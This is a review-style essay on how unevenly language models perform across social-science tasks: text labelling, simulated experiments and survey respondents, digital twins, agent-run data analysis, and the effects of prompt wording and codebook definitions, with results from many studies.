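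The benchmark also suggests that buying the strongest model doesn't guarantee the best results on a given task. Tichý and colleagues tried Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra only on the "like" task, because they were expensive. The task uses 115 examples from recorded British conversations. In "my friends have got like nose rings and stuff", "like" comments on what follows, while in "the guy was like no no no" it introduces reported speech. Fable narrowly beat Astra, but Gemini 3.5 Flash, which costs much less, beat both.

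With only 115 examples, the order could easily be luck. Each example is worth almost a percentage point, and a model that labelled 109 correctly could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 89 to 98 percent. The result still shows that a model's general reputation and price are weak reasons to skip comparing models on the task itself, but it doesn't show that Gemini 3.5 Flash is better at this task in general. We also can't tell from it whether the two flagships are more even across tasks, since they attempted only one.

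Jev shows more clearly how much rankings can vary. It scored higher than all 19 chatbots at identifying Indian English features, with 64.0 against 59.8 for the best of them, although that difference was within the margin of error. But on learners' prepositions, Tichý and colleagues found it the least accurate of the models they tried, at 87.3 percent.

### An experiment that would answer the question

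The existing studies compare models on different tasks, or on the same tasks with a flawed baseline. A better experiment would run several generations of models at the same time on a large set of new tasks. Researchers could contribute codebooks and texts from their unpublished studies, so that the labels could not be in any model's training data. The set should include pairs of tasks that look alike, such as politeness and empathy, and both familiar and unusual constructs.

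At least two people would label every text independently. How often they agreed would help separate tasks that are hard for everyone from those that are hard mainly for chatbots. The models would get several versions of each prompt, including a short one like those used in 2023 and one with the full codebook, and would run at low and high reasoning effort. The software would restrict answers to the permitted labels and count any failures separately.

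The main outcome would be how much each model's scores, corrected for chance, vary across tasks. Researchers should also compare each model with a human annotator on every task, because the average score can improve while performance on a few tasks stays as bad as before. If current models are general measuring instruments, the newest ones should come close to the human annotators on nearly every task, including the unusual ones. If models still fall far short on some tasks, even with full codebooks and high effort, researchers still need to check performance on each task.

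The number of tasks matters more than the number of texts. The experiment would need about 50 tasks to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-third fall in the standard deviation, and about 160 for a one-fifth fall. These figures assume that scores are roughly normal and that two models' scores are only weakly related across tasks; a stronger relation would reduce the number of tasks needed. The collection of 1,141 tasks from Hugging Face is large enough, but its labels were already public and a model supplied the definitions.

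Tichý and colleagues point out that companies retire old commercial models, after which nobody can run them on a new task. This makes it harder to track how the differences between tasks change from one generation of models to the next. Open models would be the safest choice for this because researchers can keep copies.

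## Does the unevenness extend to simulation, prediction and data analysis?

Nearly all the comparisons so far concern labelling, but chatbots are also uneven at the other work social scientists give them. Failures in that work can be harder to spot, because researchers can't check a simulated survey until someone has collected the human answers.

Lehr, Caliskan and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT as Research Scientist*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four tasks from psychological research. The first was to find 20 influential articles on each of 25 topics. The second was to comment on fictional research plans that contained bad statistical practices, such as ending data collection as soon as a result became significant. Coders scored each comment out of 10. The third was to reproduce patterns of cultural bias that researchers had already found in large collections of text. The fourth was to predict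 results that could not have been in the training data.

| Job | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| References that it invented | 36.0% | 5.4% |
| References that were real and relevant | 30.8% | 50.8% |
| Points for catching obvious flaws | 5.39 | 8.86 |
| Points for catching subtle flaws | 4.05 | 7.26 |
| Reproducing known patterns | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Predicting new results | Failed | Failed |

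The 5.4 percent figure excludes references that GPT-4 flagged as possibly fictional. With those included, GPT-4 invented 23 percent of its references, though it flagged 84 percent of the invented ones. The newer model was much better at two of the tasks but no better at predicting new results, so progress was as uneven here as it later was in labelling.

The reference figures are now mainly of historical interest, because current chatbots can look up articles online instead of recalling them. They can also carry out whole data analyses, which Lehr and colleagues didn't test. Their distinction between simulating known results and predicting new ones is less dated, although the next large study seemed to contradict it.

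### Predicting the results of experiments

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects. They had GPT-4 simulate how such samples would answer under each condition and took the difference between conditions as its predicted effect. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The correlation stayed high for experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization doesn't seem to explain it.

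GPT-4 failed at predicting new results in one study and did very well in another, most likely because the two prediction tasks were very different. Lehr and colleagues deliberately looked for highly novel patterns. The other task was to predict how a message shifts Americans' answers to a survey question. Such effects are more familiar, and a model can probably work out much of them from other things people have written.

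Even a correlation of 0.85 is a poor guide to how well GPT-4 predicts the results of any single study. The 476 effects come from experiments on very different subjects, and that variety raises the correlation, just as mixing weak and strong models did for benchmark scores. Someone choosing between ten similar messages for one campaign has to distinguish effects that are close together. Hewitt and colleagues later added 15 "megastudies", which test many treatments at once. The correlations in these were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. GPT-4 also overestimated effect sizes, an error that doesn't lower a correlation.

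In a stricter test, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) had GPT-4 play the participants in 154 experiments from five psychology and management journals (*Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*). They counted an effect as replicated if it was statistically significant in the original direction. They separated main effects from interactions, where an effect depends on another variable, as when a message persuades only younger people.

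| Journal | Main effects replicated | Interactions replicated |
|---|---|---|
| All five journals | 76% of 417 | 47% of 83 |
| *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* | 80% of 153 | 67% of 33 |
| *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes* | 80% of 81 | 11% of 19 |
| *Academy of Management Journal* | 52% of 21 | 57% of 7 |

The first two journals in the table have the same rate for main effects but very different rates for interactions. Some of these numbers are small, and effects from the same article tend to succeed or fail together, so I wouldn't read much into the 52 percent. But *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024), which covers 133 findings on media effects, also reports a gap, with rates of 76 percent for main effects and 27 percent for interactions.

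Human replications also do worse on interactions, usually because they have too few participants. Sample size probably doesn't explain GPT-4's results, because Cui and colleagues could simulate as many participants as they liked and estimated their average chance of detecting a real effect at almost 99 percent. GPT-4 was also less likely to replicate studies about race, ethics or moral judgment, perhaps because developers train models to be careful on such subjects.

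In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou later extended the work to 156 experiments and added Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) gives the updated rates as 73 to 81 percent for main effects and 46 to 63 percent for interactions.

The most worrying figure in the first version concerns experiments that had found no effect. GPT-4 produced a significant result for 71.6 percent of those null findings, almost as often as it replicated real ones. Suppose half of a researcher's ideas work. Among the ideas that gave a significant result in simulation, the share that work would be

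0.76 / (0.76 + 0.716), or about 51 percent

The simulation would have given the researcher little evidence about whether an effect exists, though somewhat more than the 71.6 percent figure implies. Some of the original null results were probably real effects that the human study missed, and the figure seems to include significant results in either direction. A replication rate means little without the false-positive rate, just as recall means little without precision.

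Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, had GPT-4o simulate three experiments on foreign-policy decisions by individuals and groups. One tests whether people accept more risk when a choice is framed as a loss. The simulated effects matched the human ones in all three experiments on individuals. For groups, GPT-4o got the direction of the effect right in five of six comparisons, but random guessing would get at least five right about 11 percent of the time. The human results also date from 2022, so GPT-4o may have seen them in training. Zhu and colleagues recommend using simulation only to decide which treatments are worth testing on people.

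### Averages, individuals and the variation between them

Researchers also want to simulate particular people with "digital twins", chatbots that receive detailed information about one real person and are meant to answer as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes and compared people's answers with those of their twins. In the table, accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between a person's answer and their twin's, measured as a fraction of the response scale's range. The correlation measures whether people who score higher than others also have twins that score higher.

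| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Random answers reach an accuracy of 0.629, so 0.748 is a modest result. The 500 answers added almost nothing to accuracy, but they improved the correlation.

The correlations also varied widely around the average of 0.20. The correlation was about 0.56 for a measure of how little control people felt they had. Correlations tended to be higher for personality and cognitive skills, and lower for politics and for questions where one answer is more socially acceptable. The twins showed a strong "default effect" (the tendency to stay with a preselected option) in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues suspect the classic result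 was in the training data, which would fit the distinction Lehr and colleagues drew.

An earlier study of twins based on interviews reported much higher correlations, but it calculated them across questions for each person. A twin can do well on that measure by predicting answers that nearly everyone gives, such as liking holidays and disliking queues. Social scientists more often want to know which people differ from the rest.

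Newer models did not fix this. Peng and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, but the best correlation, 0.232, came from the older GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned down. Training on human data looks more promising. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), training a model on some conditions of a study improved its predictions for the others by 71 percent, though this approach still requires human participants for the conditions used in training.

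The differences are as large within a single political survey. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) compares simulated and real answers to 133 questions from the CCES, a large American election survey. The model was right 95 percent of the time about whether a person was registered to vote. Its answers to that question did carry information about individuals, although answering "yes" every time might also have scored well. On the 2024 presidential vote, it gave nearly the same answer for everybody, whatever their demographics. For 40 of the 133 questions, the simulated answers did not help in estimating the real ones. A researcher could not have identified those 40 questions from the average agreement, which was 61.1 percent on a scale that adjusts for differences between questions.

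A simulation can also get the averages right but the variation wrong. Powdthavee (2026), in *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, gave six current models the profiles of 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories and asked them to estimate each person's life satisfaction. The profiles included which of ten income groups each person belonged to.

| Source | Rise in average satisfaction per income step | Standard deviation within income groups |
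|---|---|---|
| People | 0.22 | 2.17 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.24 | 1.64 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.24 | 1.02 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.25 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.26 | 0.86 |

All six models reproduced the rise with income, though slightly too steeply. They understated the variation within income groups by 24 to 60 percent, but correctly showed more variation among poorer people than among richer ones.

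Some compression is unavoidable when a model gives its best guess for each person, because nobody can predict everything about a person from a profile. If a profile explains a share *R²* of the variation in people's answers, then

standard deviation of the best guesses = √R² × standard deviation of the answers

With an *R²* of 0.16, even ideal guesses would have a standard deviation 60 percent smaller than that of the actual values. Powdthavee found that much compression for GPT-5.6 Luna. By the same formula, Gemini's wider spread isn't necessarily better, since some of it could be noise.

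Problems arise when researchers treat a model's best guesses as a simulated population. Suppose average satisfaction is 7 out of 10 and the scores are roughly normal. With the human standard deviation, about 8 percent of people would score below 4. With GPT-5.6 Luna's smaller standard deviation, fewer than one in a thousand would. Researchers could still use such simulated scores to study average satisfaction by income, but not to estimate how many people are miserable.

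More realistic variation would not be enough either. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found that, in tests on climate attitudes and behaviour, simulated data's resemblance to human data was not a reliable sign of accurate treatment effects. The tests used lightweight versions of three models, so larger ones might do better.

### Three kinds of spread

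Performance can vary across tasks, as with the twins that do better on personality than on politics. It can also vary across repeated runs of one task, and different models can disagree about the same task. People call all three "unreliability", but the remedies differ. Repeating the question might have helped with NIST's logic problems, but it addresses only variation between runs. An error that a model makes every time requires another model or a human.

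In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT ten times whether each of 719 hypotheses from marketing and management articles was true. Accuracy rose from 76.5 percent with GPT-3.5 in 2024 to 80 percent with GPT-5 mini in 2025. These results provide little evidence about the strongest models.

In 2025, the model was right all ten times on 72.9 percent of the hypotheses and wrong all ten times on 13.9 percent. Its results were therefore consistent on 86.8 percent of the hypotheses, not 72.9 percent, as the science news site SciTechDaily reported. Asking again would expose some of the errors on the remaining 13.2 percent, where the model's answers varied, but none on the 13.9 percent it got wrong every time.

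The 80 percent accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because the model nearly always answered "true". It was right on only 16.4 percent of the hypotheses that the original studies had not supported. Its overall accuracy could reach 80 percent only if at least 76 percent of the hypotheses had been supported, so a program that always answered "true" would score at least 76 percent. Cicek and colleagues corrected for guessing by assuming that chance accuracy was 50 percent, and got an adjusted score of 60 percent. Cohen's kappa, which accounts for the actual mix of hypotheses, could not be above about 0.23.

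The same bias complicates the comparison between types of hypothesis, because a model that labels nearly every hypothesis true will do best on whichever type the original studies supported most often. Accuracy was about 93 percent for mediation (one thing affects another through a third), 82 percent for main effects and 74 percent for moderation (another name for interaction). Cicek and colleagues see a weakness in conditional reasoning, and the low interaction rates in simulated experiments also suggest this.

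Models can give very consistent answers across runs and still disagree with one another. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?*, Mahmud, Ullah and colleagues (2026) had 34 models rate the likeability of 12 fictional students three times each. Agreement between a model's own runs averaged 0.965, where 1 means identical ratings. The models also put the students in almost the same order, but their average ratings ranged from 3.87 to 5.09 on a seven-point scale. Repeating the question with one model would not reveal that another model rated everybody a point higher. Models also disagree when labelling texts, and *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that this disagreement can change the effects a study estimates.

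### Data analysis

*Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) kept the task and the model fixed, so its results show differences between runs. The task came from a 2016 competition in which teams of statisticians each wrote a script to estimate a treatment's effect in 7,700 datasets. The organisers had simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true effects. ChatGPT Codex 5.2 got the same instructions as the human teams and wrote 20 scripts.

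| Result | Scripts |
|---|---|
| About as accurate as the middle-ranked human entries | 8 |
| Less accurate, without extreme errors | 4 |
| Extreme errors | 5 |
| Did not run | 3 |

None matched the best human entries. The typical errors of the five extreme scripts ranged from about 3 standard deviations of the outcome to more than 200 billion. An effect of 0.8 standard deviations would usually count as large. Two scripts were so far off that the average error of all 17 working scripts is about 19 billion standard deviations, which is not representative of any of them.

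Margins of error that are too narrow are probably a greater danger than the enormous errors, because they are much harder to notice. Any researcher would notice an enormous error, and an agent that tests its own code should catch a script that doesn't run. But nearly all of the model's 95 percent intervals contained the true effect less than 95 percent of the time, and researchers working with real data can't check for this because they don't know the true effect. Many of the human entries had the same fault, generally to a lesser degree.

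Human analysts can make larger errors than AI analysts. Menkveld (2026) compared human and AI analysts who had tested the same hypotheses about financial markets. Some of the human estimates were below −100,000 percent, while none of the AI estimates were that extreme.

Language models have had mixed results in reanalysing published studies. According to *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), a language model's estimate was within 0.05 of the original effect size for 24 percent of studies and within 0.20 for half of them. A few estimates were very far off. For some studies, only newly collected data were available, so even a perfect analyst might have got a different answer.

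Perrett and colleagues' task had a right answer, but tasks often don't. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, gave 150 AI agents the same ten years of trading data for a large American stock fund and asked how six features of the market had changed. Each agent worked alone; 100 ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Claude Opus 4.6. The last column of the table below gives the width of the middle half of their estimates.

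| What the agents estimated | Median change per year | Width of the middle half |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted spread (a trading cost) | −6.2% | 0.4 points |
| Volatility within the day | +3.1% | 0.5 points |
| Realized spread (traders' gross profit) | +4.8% | 5.3 points |
| Price impact of trades | −10.3% | 10.3 points |
| Trading volume | +5.8% | 10.7 points |

All 150 agents found that the quoted spread had fallen. On volume, 90 agents counted dollars and found growth of about 6 percent a year, while 60 counted shares and found a decline of about 5 percent. Both answers can be correct if the share price rose. The question didn't specify dollars or shares, so adding more agents would not have settled the disagreement. In a follow-up, *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) calculated that this choice explained 95 percent of the variation in the volume estimates.

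Much of the disagreement was between the two models. To measure market efficiency, 87 percent of the Sonnet agents used one statistic and all 50 Opus agents used another. Someone who ran only the Opus agents would have seen complete agreement and might have concluded that there was no choice to make. The agents also tried a narrower set of methods than human teams had in an earlier, similar study.

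AI agents can be brought to agree, but agreement doesn't make them right. Written reviews from other AI agents barely changed how much the agents disagreed. After the agents saw the five top-rated reports, their estimates converged on most questions, and 62 of the 87 agents that had used the first efficiency statistic switched to the second. Gao and Xiao attribute this to imitation.

Other studies have found that agents can reach opposite conclusions on topics besides stock markets. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), independent runs on each of three datasets often disagreed about whether the data supported a hypothesis. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, assigned agents personas with different beliefs, and the agents' findings tended to follow those beliefs. On immigration data that 42 human teams had already analysed, the agents reproduced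 72 percent of the gap between ideological camps.

Independent AI reviewers passed 86 percent of these reports, and a majority of human experts passed 78 percent. GPT-4 could catch bad practice when Lehr and colleagues described it in a research plan, but a finished report usually presents one defensible analysis and leaves out the others.

Gao and Xiao's follow-up therefore has agents list the defensible analyses of a published study, discard the invalid ones and run the rest. They tried it on ten papers from a management journal, at a cost of tens of dollars each. The agents first reproduced every paper's original estimates from the authors' files. Across the alternative analyses, the effect usually kept its direction but often lost statistical significance. For two of the papers, none of the valid analyses kept the published result significant.

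## How wording, definitions and domain knowledge make similar tasks differ

The AI agents that disagreed about trading volume had all received the same question, but it didn't say whether to count dollars or shares. Labelling instructions can leave similar gaps, and a model then applies its own definition of "empathy" or "protest". A low score can also come from the phrasing of the prompt or from missing specialist knowledge. Researchers need to know the cause, because rewording a prompt won't give a model knowledge of game theory, and a well-informed model will still mislabel texts if it applies the wrong definition.

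### Prompt wording

When a language model labels a text, it gives each possible label a probability. Rewording the prompt will rarely change the answer if one label is much more probable than the others, but changing a single word may be enough if two labels are almost equally probable. Rewording should therefore mostly affect the texts the model is unsure about.

Researchers disagree about how much prompt wording matters in practice. Asirvatham and colleagues found very little effect. They rewrote their standard prompt in 100 styles and had GPT use each version to rate 300 passages from State of the Union addresses on ten attributes. One version was 563 words of mock-archaic English ("Peruse thou the whole of the foregoing text"), and another was in text-message slang. The average correlation with the standard prompt's ratings ranged from 0.76 for isolationism to 0.98 for a focus on foreign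 policy, and very short prompts did about as well as long ones. Nobody had rated the passages by hand, so the test measured only whether the ratings were stable.

Pangakis and colleagues also found small effects when they revised their codebooks after reading GPT-4's mistakes. Precision rose on most tasks, but recall fell more often than it rose, so the revisions seem mainly to have made GPT-4 less likely to flag a text. They measured these changes on the same texts they had used to find the mistakes, so the gains on new texts may be even smaller. GPT-4 did no better on tasks where they had the original codebook than on those where they had only a description from the published article.

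Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, warn economists that "seemingly innocuous choices" of model and prompt can lead to very different estimates. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which four small open models read news reports and labeled what one political actor had done to another, using a codebook with 15 categories. Reversing the order of the codebook's entries changed 21.2 percent of the answers in a test on 312 reports, although every label and definition stayed the same.

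*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, had 18 models label texts for 37 published tasks and examined what predicted wrong statistical conclusions. The choice of task accounted for 20.8 percent of the explained variance, and two prompt choices together accounted for about 0.1 percent. These figures do not settle whether these effects are small, because the whole analysis explained only 15.4 percent of the variance in wrong conclusions. The task's share of the total variance was about 3 percent.

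The figure for prompts covers only two choices, whether to include labelled examples and whether to give detailed instructions, so it doesn't measure the effect of rewording. The analysis also included each prompt's F1 score as a separate predictor. If detailed instructions led to better labels, and better labels to fewer wrong conclusions, most of that benefit would be counted as an effect of the F1 score. Baumann and colleagues say the score probably hides effects of prompt detail.

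### Large effects that cancel out

In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, a Wharton School report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o each of a set of very hard science questions 100 times. They began the prompt with "Please" in one version and "I order you" in another. On individual questions, this changed the share of correct answers by up to 60 percentage points. GPT-4o did better with "Please" on some questions and with "I order you" on others, and the differences balanced out over the full set.

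With 100 attempts per version, the standard error of the difference is at most about 7 points, so chance can't explain a difference of 60 points. Politeness makes no difference to the overall score, so someone who looked only at that score would miss its effect on many of the questions.

On a yes-or-no task, two prompts could likewise each be 80 percent accurate and still produce different labels for up to 40 percent of the texts, if they led the model to make mistakes on different texts. Counting changed labels, as He and colleagues did, would reveal a large effect of wording that comparing accuracy would miss.

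This doesn't explain everything, because prompts sometimes change average accuracy too. Ibrahim and Zaki found such a change on implicit hate speech when they asked the model for its confidence.

### When wording matters

Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, propose that wording matters mainly when the instructions are sparse or the model is small. They tested this by having four models label chat messages from economics experiments, either for whether a message contained a promise or for how strategically its writer was thinking. The models were GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4 nano, and a large and a small version of Alibaba's open Qwen 3.5.

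Each model got either one-line instructions or the full codebook written for human annotators. The researchers then varied the layout, for example by replacing bullet points with prose. They also varied the framing by adding or removing a sentence about the kind of experiment and a role for the model to play, such as an expert behavioural economist. The table shows the number of comparisons, pooled over the four models, in which accuracy changed significantly.

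| What changed | With one-line instructions | With the full codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 12 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| Framing | 18 of 36 | 4 of 36 |

The full codebook removed most of the effects. Three of the four framing effects that remained were gains of about 3 points for GPT-5.4 when the prompt named the kind of experiment, which arguably adds information rather than just changing the wording. With one-line instructions, the effects had no consistent direction, so a layout that helped one model on one task could hurt elsewhere. Translating prompts without examples into Turkish or German and back into English changed accuracy by less than 1 point.

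The proposal fits most of the other evidence. The models that He and colleagues tested had a detailed codebook but were small (7 to 9 billion parameters). The Wharton questions came with almost no instructions and were hard enough that GPT-4o's answers were uncertain.

The State of the Union ratings fit less well, because very short prompts gave stable results there, probably since "patriotic rhetoric" needs little explanation. How much instruction a model needs depends on how well it can already apply the concept, so one line can be enough for patriotism and far too little for a technical term from game theory.

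Çelebi and Penczynski caution that their material was unusually favourable. The codebooks define their categories through formal models, and the messages come from people playing a game with fixed rules. They also scored the language models only on messages where two human annotators had agreed. Tweets and parliamentary speeches are more varied, and many social-science codebooks are closer to the study's one-line version than to its full one.

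### Codebook meaning and everyday meaning

*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2024) distinguishes a broad concept, such as protest, from the precise definition a project uses. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or cause, while CAMEO, a coding scheme for political events, excludes them. A model that labels such a rally a protest will be right under the first definition and wrong under the second, even if it understood the text equally well both times.

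Some codebooks define terms very differently from ordinary usage. In a dataset on political violence in Pakistan, an angry mob that beat police officers during a raid on a gambling den counts as a "violent political demonstration" because the police were involved. An attack on two brothers by rivals in a land dispute counts as a riot because the motive wasn't political. Most people would probably call the first a riot and the second an assault.

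Models may apply the everyday meaning of a label because researchers gave them only the label or a brief description, or they may rely on that meaning even when given the full codebook. Halterman and Keith found that open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters had trouble following codebooks. Training these models on human-coded examples improved their results by up to 55 percent.

He and colleagues tested whether models relied on the familiar meanings of labels by swapping the labels. For example, the definition of protest appeared under the label "mobilize", so a model that followed the definitions would label a hunger strike "mobilize". Performance after the swap was low. However, the instructions and some definitions still used the old names, so the codebook contradicted itself, and He and colleagues warn that the test doesn't isolate the effect of familiar meanings.

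Larger models can follow a narrow definition in at least some conditions. Asirvatham and colleagues generated 3,000 tweets about clean energy, landscapes or wildlife and had GPT rate how pro-environment they were. Without a definition, the wildlife tweets averaged 85 out of 100. When the definition limited the rating to clean energy, they averaged 6, while the clean-energy tweets stayed at 93. This is good evidence that GPT can set aside a term's everyday meaning when instructed to. But the tweets were short and clear, and the definition explicitly excluded everything else, which real codebooks seldom do.

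### Empathy under two definitions

The empathy task in the benchmark by Ziems and colleagues shows how much damage a mismatch can do. Its codebook counts only exploration, meaning questions about the other person's situation. Suppose somebody writes that they failed their driving test again and can't face telling their parents. The replies below are invented.

| Reply | In everyday terms | Codebook label |
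|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry. I failed three times and cried every time." | Very empathetic | None |
| "What happened?" | Fairly neutral | Weak |
| "Which part went wrong, and what do you think your parents will say?" | Interested | Strong |
| "That sounds awful. Which part went wrong?" | Very empathetic | Strong |

The two meanings lead to the same answer for the last reply and opposite answers for the first. If warmth and question-asking were unrelated in the test set, a model that judged warmth perfectly would be right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. A model that scores at chance can therefore be measuring something else very well.

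The chatbots may have scored low on empathy because they followed the word's everyday meaning, but one result doesn't fit that explanation. A model using the everyday meaning would rate warm replies highly even if they asked nothing, so it should do badly on replies with no exploration. Jev, the commercial labelling system, recognised nearly all of those replies and hardly any of the ones with strong exploration. It may have applied too strict a standard for empathy, or simply favoured one answer when uncertain. To find out, a researcher could compare a model's labels for warm replies without questions and cool replies with them.

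### More categories

The number of categories matters because a chatbot has to distinguish each one from the others. Two categories form one pair, 15 form 105, and the 142 policy categories in one of the codebooks Halterman and Keith used form 10,011. Only some of these pairs are easy to confuse, but a long codebook has to contain rules for all of them.

Adding rules for one category at a time may not help. Halterman and Keith point out that a model asked only whether a drone strike is an assassination might reasonably answer yes. The correct answer under the codebook on Pakistan is no, because drone assassinations have their own category.

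The 15 categories used by He and colleagues fall into four broader groups, and those groups fall into cooperation and conflict, so the researchers could score the same answers at three levels of detail. The table shows the average macro-F1 of their four models.

| Categories | Label names only | With detailed guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.893 | 0.914 |
| 4 | 0.597 | 0.808 |
| 15 | 0.457 | 0.633 |

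Label names were nearly enough to tell cooperation from conflict, but the finer categories depend on distinctions the names don't convey. Under the codebook, an activist announcing a hunger strike against the security forces counts as a threat. Going on hunger strike is a protest, and ending one after negotiations is "yielding", which counts as cooperation. All three reports would contain the words "hunger strike", so a model that matched words to labels would probably label each one a protest.

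An older system designed for this codebook reached 0.824 on the 15 categories. It compares each text with hand-written statements and uses a decision tree to decide whether an action was promised, carried out or stopped. The chatbots' lower scores therefore don't come only from ambiguous texts or bad gold labels. Asking the chatbots to reason step by step worked no better than giving them the detailed codebook, so the older system's advantage probably came from having the right steps written out.

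### Seven models and 1,946 earnings calls

Long texts add another difficulty. Unlike a tweet, which usually makes one point, an hour of conversation contains passages that support different conclusions, and definitions rarely specify how much weight to give each. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) tested models on the question-and-answer sessions from 1,946 earnings calls, in which the managers of large American companies answer questions from financial analysts. The managers' answers averaged about 3,900 words per call.

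Seven inexpensive models from different developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored every call on 13 measures using the same definitions, scales and instructions. The study had no human scores, so it shows whether the models agreed but not which was right.

The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of models and the share of score variation that came from differences between calls on which the models agreed.

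| Measure | Correlation between models | Share from the calls |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.85 | 74% |
| Integrity | 0.32 | 13% |
| Share of specific words | 0.23 | 4% |
| Average of all 13 measures | 0.52 | 34% |

The rest of the variation came from the models. On average, about half of it came from some models giving consistently higher scores than others, and half from models judging particular calls differently.

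An example of the second kind of disagreement is a November 2024 call in which managers at the retailer Best Buy discussed import tariffs. OpenAI's model gave the call a political-risk score of 0.75 out of 1 and cited the tariffs as the reason. Alibaba's model also mentioned the tariffs but scored the risk at zero, treating them as an ordinary business matter. The prompt's definition of political risk evidently allowed both readings.

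Alibaba's and Anthropic's models gave a political-risk score of zero to more than 99 percent of the calls. The prompt said to return zero if a call contained no explicit reference to political risk, and these two models seem to have applied that instruction very strictly. The other five models scored 12 to 42 percent of the same calls above zero.

Boustanifar and Mansouri considered two other explanations for why the models disagreed. If the calls themselves were ambiguous, human analysts should also have disagreed more about the companies whose calls divided the models, but the two were not significantly linked. If the models differed because some had training data from after the calls, models with similar cut-off dates should have agreed more, but they didn't. The most plausible cause is therefore that the models apply the same instructions differently.

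The average of the seven models' scores ranked the calls fairly reliably on most measures, but the level of the scores depended heavily on which models were included. A researcher who relied on just one model could also get quite different findings depending on which one they chose. For example, the estimated relation between climate risk and stock returns ranged from −0.4 to +0.2.

### Why an explicit rule didn't help

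The models' scores agreed least on the measure with the clearest definition, with a correlation of only 0.23. That measure was the number of specific words, such as names, dates and sums of money, divided by the total number of words, which should have left less to interpretation than integrity does.

The models made errors in both steps. The typical number of specific items ranged from 12 per call for OpenAI's model to 100 for Google's, although the ranking of calls by number of items was somewhat more consistent across models, with a correlation of 0.43. Two models gave word totals of about a tenth of the true length, while OpenAI's gave more than twice the true length. According to its output, DeepSeek's model estimated the number of words by dividing the number of characters by 4.5.

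When Boustanifar and Mansouri replaced the models' word totals with the correct ones, the correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.47. The rule had turned a question of judgment into a counting task, which these models were bad at. An explicit rule helps only if the model can carry it out. It would be safer to have the model list the specific items and leave the counting and division to ordinary software, though the models would still disagree about which items belong on the list.

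Newer models count better. In September 2026, successors to the OpenAI and Google models rescored 250 of the calls on three of the measures.

| Measure | Correlation between the older pair | Correlation between the newer pair |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Clarity of managers' answers | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Share of specific words | 0.37 | 0.61 |

Agreement improved most on the counting task, where the newer models' scores also moved closer to those of a conventional word-counting program. It improved much less on clarity, where the concept itself is the difficulty. One would expect this if better models make fewer mistakes in carrying out instructions but still have to fill gaps in a definition themselves.

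Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, also found large differences between leading models. Three of them used the same widely used rubric to rate how exposed the same work tasks are to AI. The highest average score was 3.6 times the lowest, and agreement between models was as low as 57 percent.

### Domain knowledge

Models' training text covers some subjects, periods and varieties of language far more than others. A researcher who studies medieval letters or ritual in Melanesia might therefore expect worse labels than one who studies American tweets.

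Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation*, tested seven models on 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. The models had to identify 121 features, such as whether a ritual was a funeral, whether people danced and how much psychological discomfort it involved. On the main set of 115 features, average F1 ranged from 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the model and the prompting method. The study was published in January 2026 and included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 nano, so current models may do better.

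The scores were low partly because most features were absent from most rituals, which lowers precision. A single expert had also labelled nearly all of the main set. Two people labelled every text for six further features, which concerned people moving or singing in unison. They missed many cases but raised few false alarms, while the models tended to do the opposite. If the expert who labelled the main set also missed some features, a few of the models' apparent false alarms were probably correct.

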